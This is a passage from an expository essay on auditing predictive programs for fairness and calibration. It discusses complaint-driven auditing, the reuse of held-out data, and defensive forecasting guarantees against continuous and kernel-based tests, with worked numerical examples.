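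The mathematical version also neglects small groups. With ε = 0.01, a group that makes up 1% of cases qualifies only if the program is wrong on every case in the group and the replacement is right on all of them.

### What it means when complaints stop

Once nobody has any more valid complaints, the guarantee covers only the complaints that people made. Students in the competition mostly looked where they expected to find unfairness. Of the groups they chose by sex, 96% were women, and of the groups they chose by race, 39% were African American. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that the course had prepared the students to think about such groups. A fault that affected older men in rural areas, for example, might have gone unnoticed however serious it was.

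A lack of reported faults is also weak evidence that none exist if each person is unlikely to find one. If each of 45 teams independently had a 2% chance of finding a fault, they would all miss it 40% of the time. Fatigue and poor incentives lower each team's chance of finding a fault. Participants earned points in proportion to the reduction in error, so they earned less as the remaining faults became smaller. Globus-Harris and colleagues recommend rewards that increase over time.

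A rejected complaint can also become valid later, because the developer checks it against the current version of the program, and a later correction for one group may create the fault that someone had wrongly suspected in another. It would be sensible to store rejected complaints and recheck them whenever the program changes.

Held-out data also become less reliable with reuse, like the auditor's sample earlier. The method limits this by revealing to participants only whether their submission was accepted. Even so, the formula given by Globus-Harris and colleagues requires about 840 million held-out cases to check 10,000 submissions at ε = 0.01, while the competition had about 73,000.

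The limit on the number of complaints assumes that the true probabilities stay the same. If they change by v on average, the program's squared distance from them increases by at most 2v, which allows up to 2v/α² more complaints. For example, if a better treatment raises survival by 20 percentage points for 10% of patients, then v is 0.02, and with α = 0.05 there can be up to 16 more complaints. If the probabilities change completely, the developer might do best to start again by predicting 1/2 for everyone, after which there can be up to 100 complaints.

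### Tests that change with every prediction

A program that learns each outcome before making its next prediction doesn't need the world to stay the same. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, describe a game in which a tester bets against a forecaster. In each round, the players see a case, and the tester announces a function S that gives the size and direction of the bet for every forecast p that the forecaster might make. The forecaster then chooses p, the outcome y occurs, and the tester gains

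S(p)·(y − p)

A positive S is a bet that the outcome will be 1, and a negative S is a bet that it will be 0. The forecasts were bad if the tester makes a lot of money from these bets.

If S is continuous, the forecaster can make sure the tester never gains. If S(p) = 0 for some p, the forecaster chooses that p and there is no bet. If S is positive everywhere, the forecaster chooses 1, and y − 1 can't be positive. If S is negative everywhere, the forecaster chooses 0. These are the only possibilities, because a continuous function that is sometimes positive and sometimes negative must be zero somewhere.

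For example, suppose a physician will bet on survival if the forecast is below 70% and on death if it is above, with larger bets for larger differences. The forecaster says 70%, so the physician bets nothing. In the next round, the physician can announce a completely different betting function, based on everything that has happened so far. The forecaster only needs to know the current function.

The same method works against many tests at once. Take K tests whose functions lie between −1 and 1 and are continuous in the forecast. Give each test two accounts, one that bets on its complaint and one that bets against it, and start every account with 1/(2K). The forecaster treats all the bets together as one bet and keeps the total from rising above 1, so no account can grow by more than a factor of 2K. If each account stakes a fraction η of its money, the calculation that Vovk and colleagues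 use for a single account shows that after T rounds no test's average gap between real and predicted outcomes exceeds

ln(2K)/(ηT) + η

which is 2·√(ln(2K)/T) for the best choice of η. For 1,000 tests, this is 0.055 after 10,000 patients, and it falls to 0.01 after about 304,000.

These forecasts can be useless and still pass. If the only test compares the total number of survivors with the total of the predictions, the forecaster can predict certain survival whenever more patients have survived than predicted so far, and certain death whenever fewer have. The totals never differ by more than 1, but every patient receives an absurd prediction. Tests that take account of the case and the forecast prevent this.

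Vovk and colleagues also tried a version of their method on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. Its forecasts fell fairly quickly when the zeros began. When the ones began, they started to rise but paused around 50%. The guarantee covers this sequence because it holds however the outcomes are generated.

### What the forecaster must know about the test

The proof requires S to be continuous, which excludes a tester who bets on survival whenever the forecast is below 50% and on death otherwise. No forecast makes this bet zero. If the outcomes also go against every forecast, as they did when the opponent controlled the weather, the tester gains at least 0.5 each time.

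*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) shows that choosing at random between two numbers, the remedy from the calibration example, works for such jumps in general when there are two outcomes. Here the forecaster can say 49.9% or 50% with equal probability. The bets on survival and death then almost cancel, and the tester gains 0.0005 on average whatever happens. For this to work, the outcome and the tester's reaction to each number must both be fixed without knowledge of which number the forecaster will draw.

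In *Predictions as statements and decisions*, Vovk argues that anyone who issues probabilities as statements about the world should agree in advance on how others will test them, since the agreement gives the statements their meaning. Agreeing on a class of tests can be enough. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, give an efficient method that works against infinitely many tests, and the forecaster doesn't need to know which of them the tester will use. The method also handles outcomes more complex than yes or no, such as rainfall in all 50 American states together. A tester can then check whether the forecasts reflect that a storm in Massachusetts usually reaches Rhode Island too.

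The class is infinite but not unlimited. Before the first forecast, someone must choose a *kernel*, which determines the features that tests may use. In the simplest case, a test is any weighted sum of those features. In another of their examples, a model predicts the next word or part of a word in a text, and the features are a numerical summary of the text so far. The average gap after T predictions is then at most

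4·‖h‖·√(G/T)

where ‖h‖ measures the size of the test's weights and G the size of the features. If both are 1, a gap of 0.01 takes 160,000 predictions. Weights ten times as large require 16 million.

A physician who notices something that no combination of the features expresses is outside the class, just as the person who read the last bit was outside the order-blind class. Similarly, the tests for the rain forecasts cover averages and how pairs of states vary together, but a tester interested in rare floods might look at features of the forecast that these leave out.

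The guarantee also applies to each test over the whole sequence, so it doesn't automatically cover a person who switches between tests. Suppose a program always predicts 50%, and 60% of patients survive in January but only 40% in February, with the same number of patients each month. Over the two months, "the outcome is 1" and "the outcome is 0" both have a gap of zero. A physician who uses the first test in January and the second in February has an advantage of 0.1. To cover this physician, the developer could include the date among the features, or the physician could announce each test before the forecast, as in the betting game.

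A hospital could arrange the second of these. Before seeing the program's number, the physician would write down which predictions they would consider too low or too high for this patient, for example anything below 60% or above 80%. The program could then avoid every objection by giving a number between the two. But it would be using the physician's own estimate, so its success would not show that it had any information about the patient beyond what the physician had just provided.
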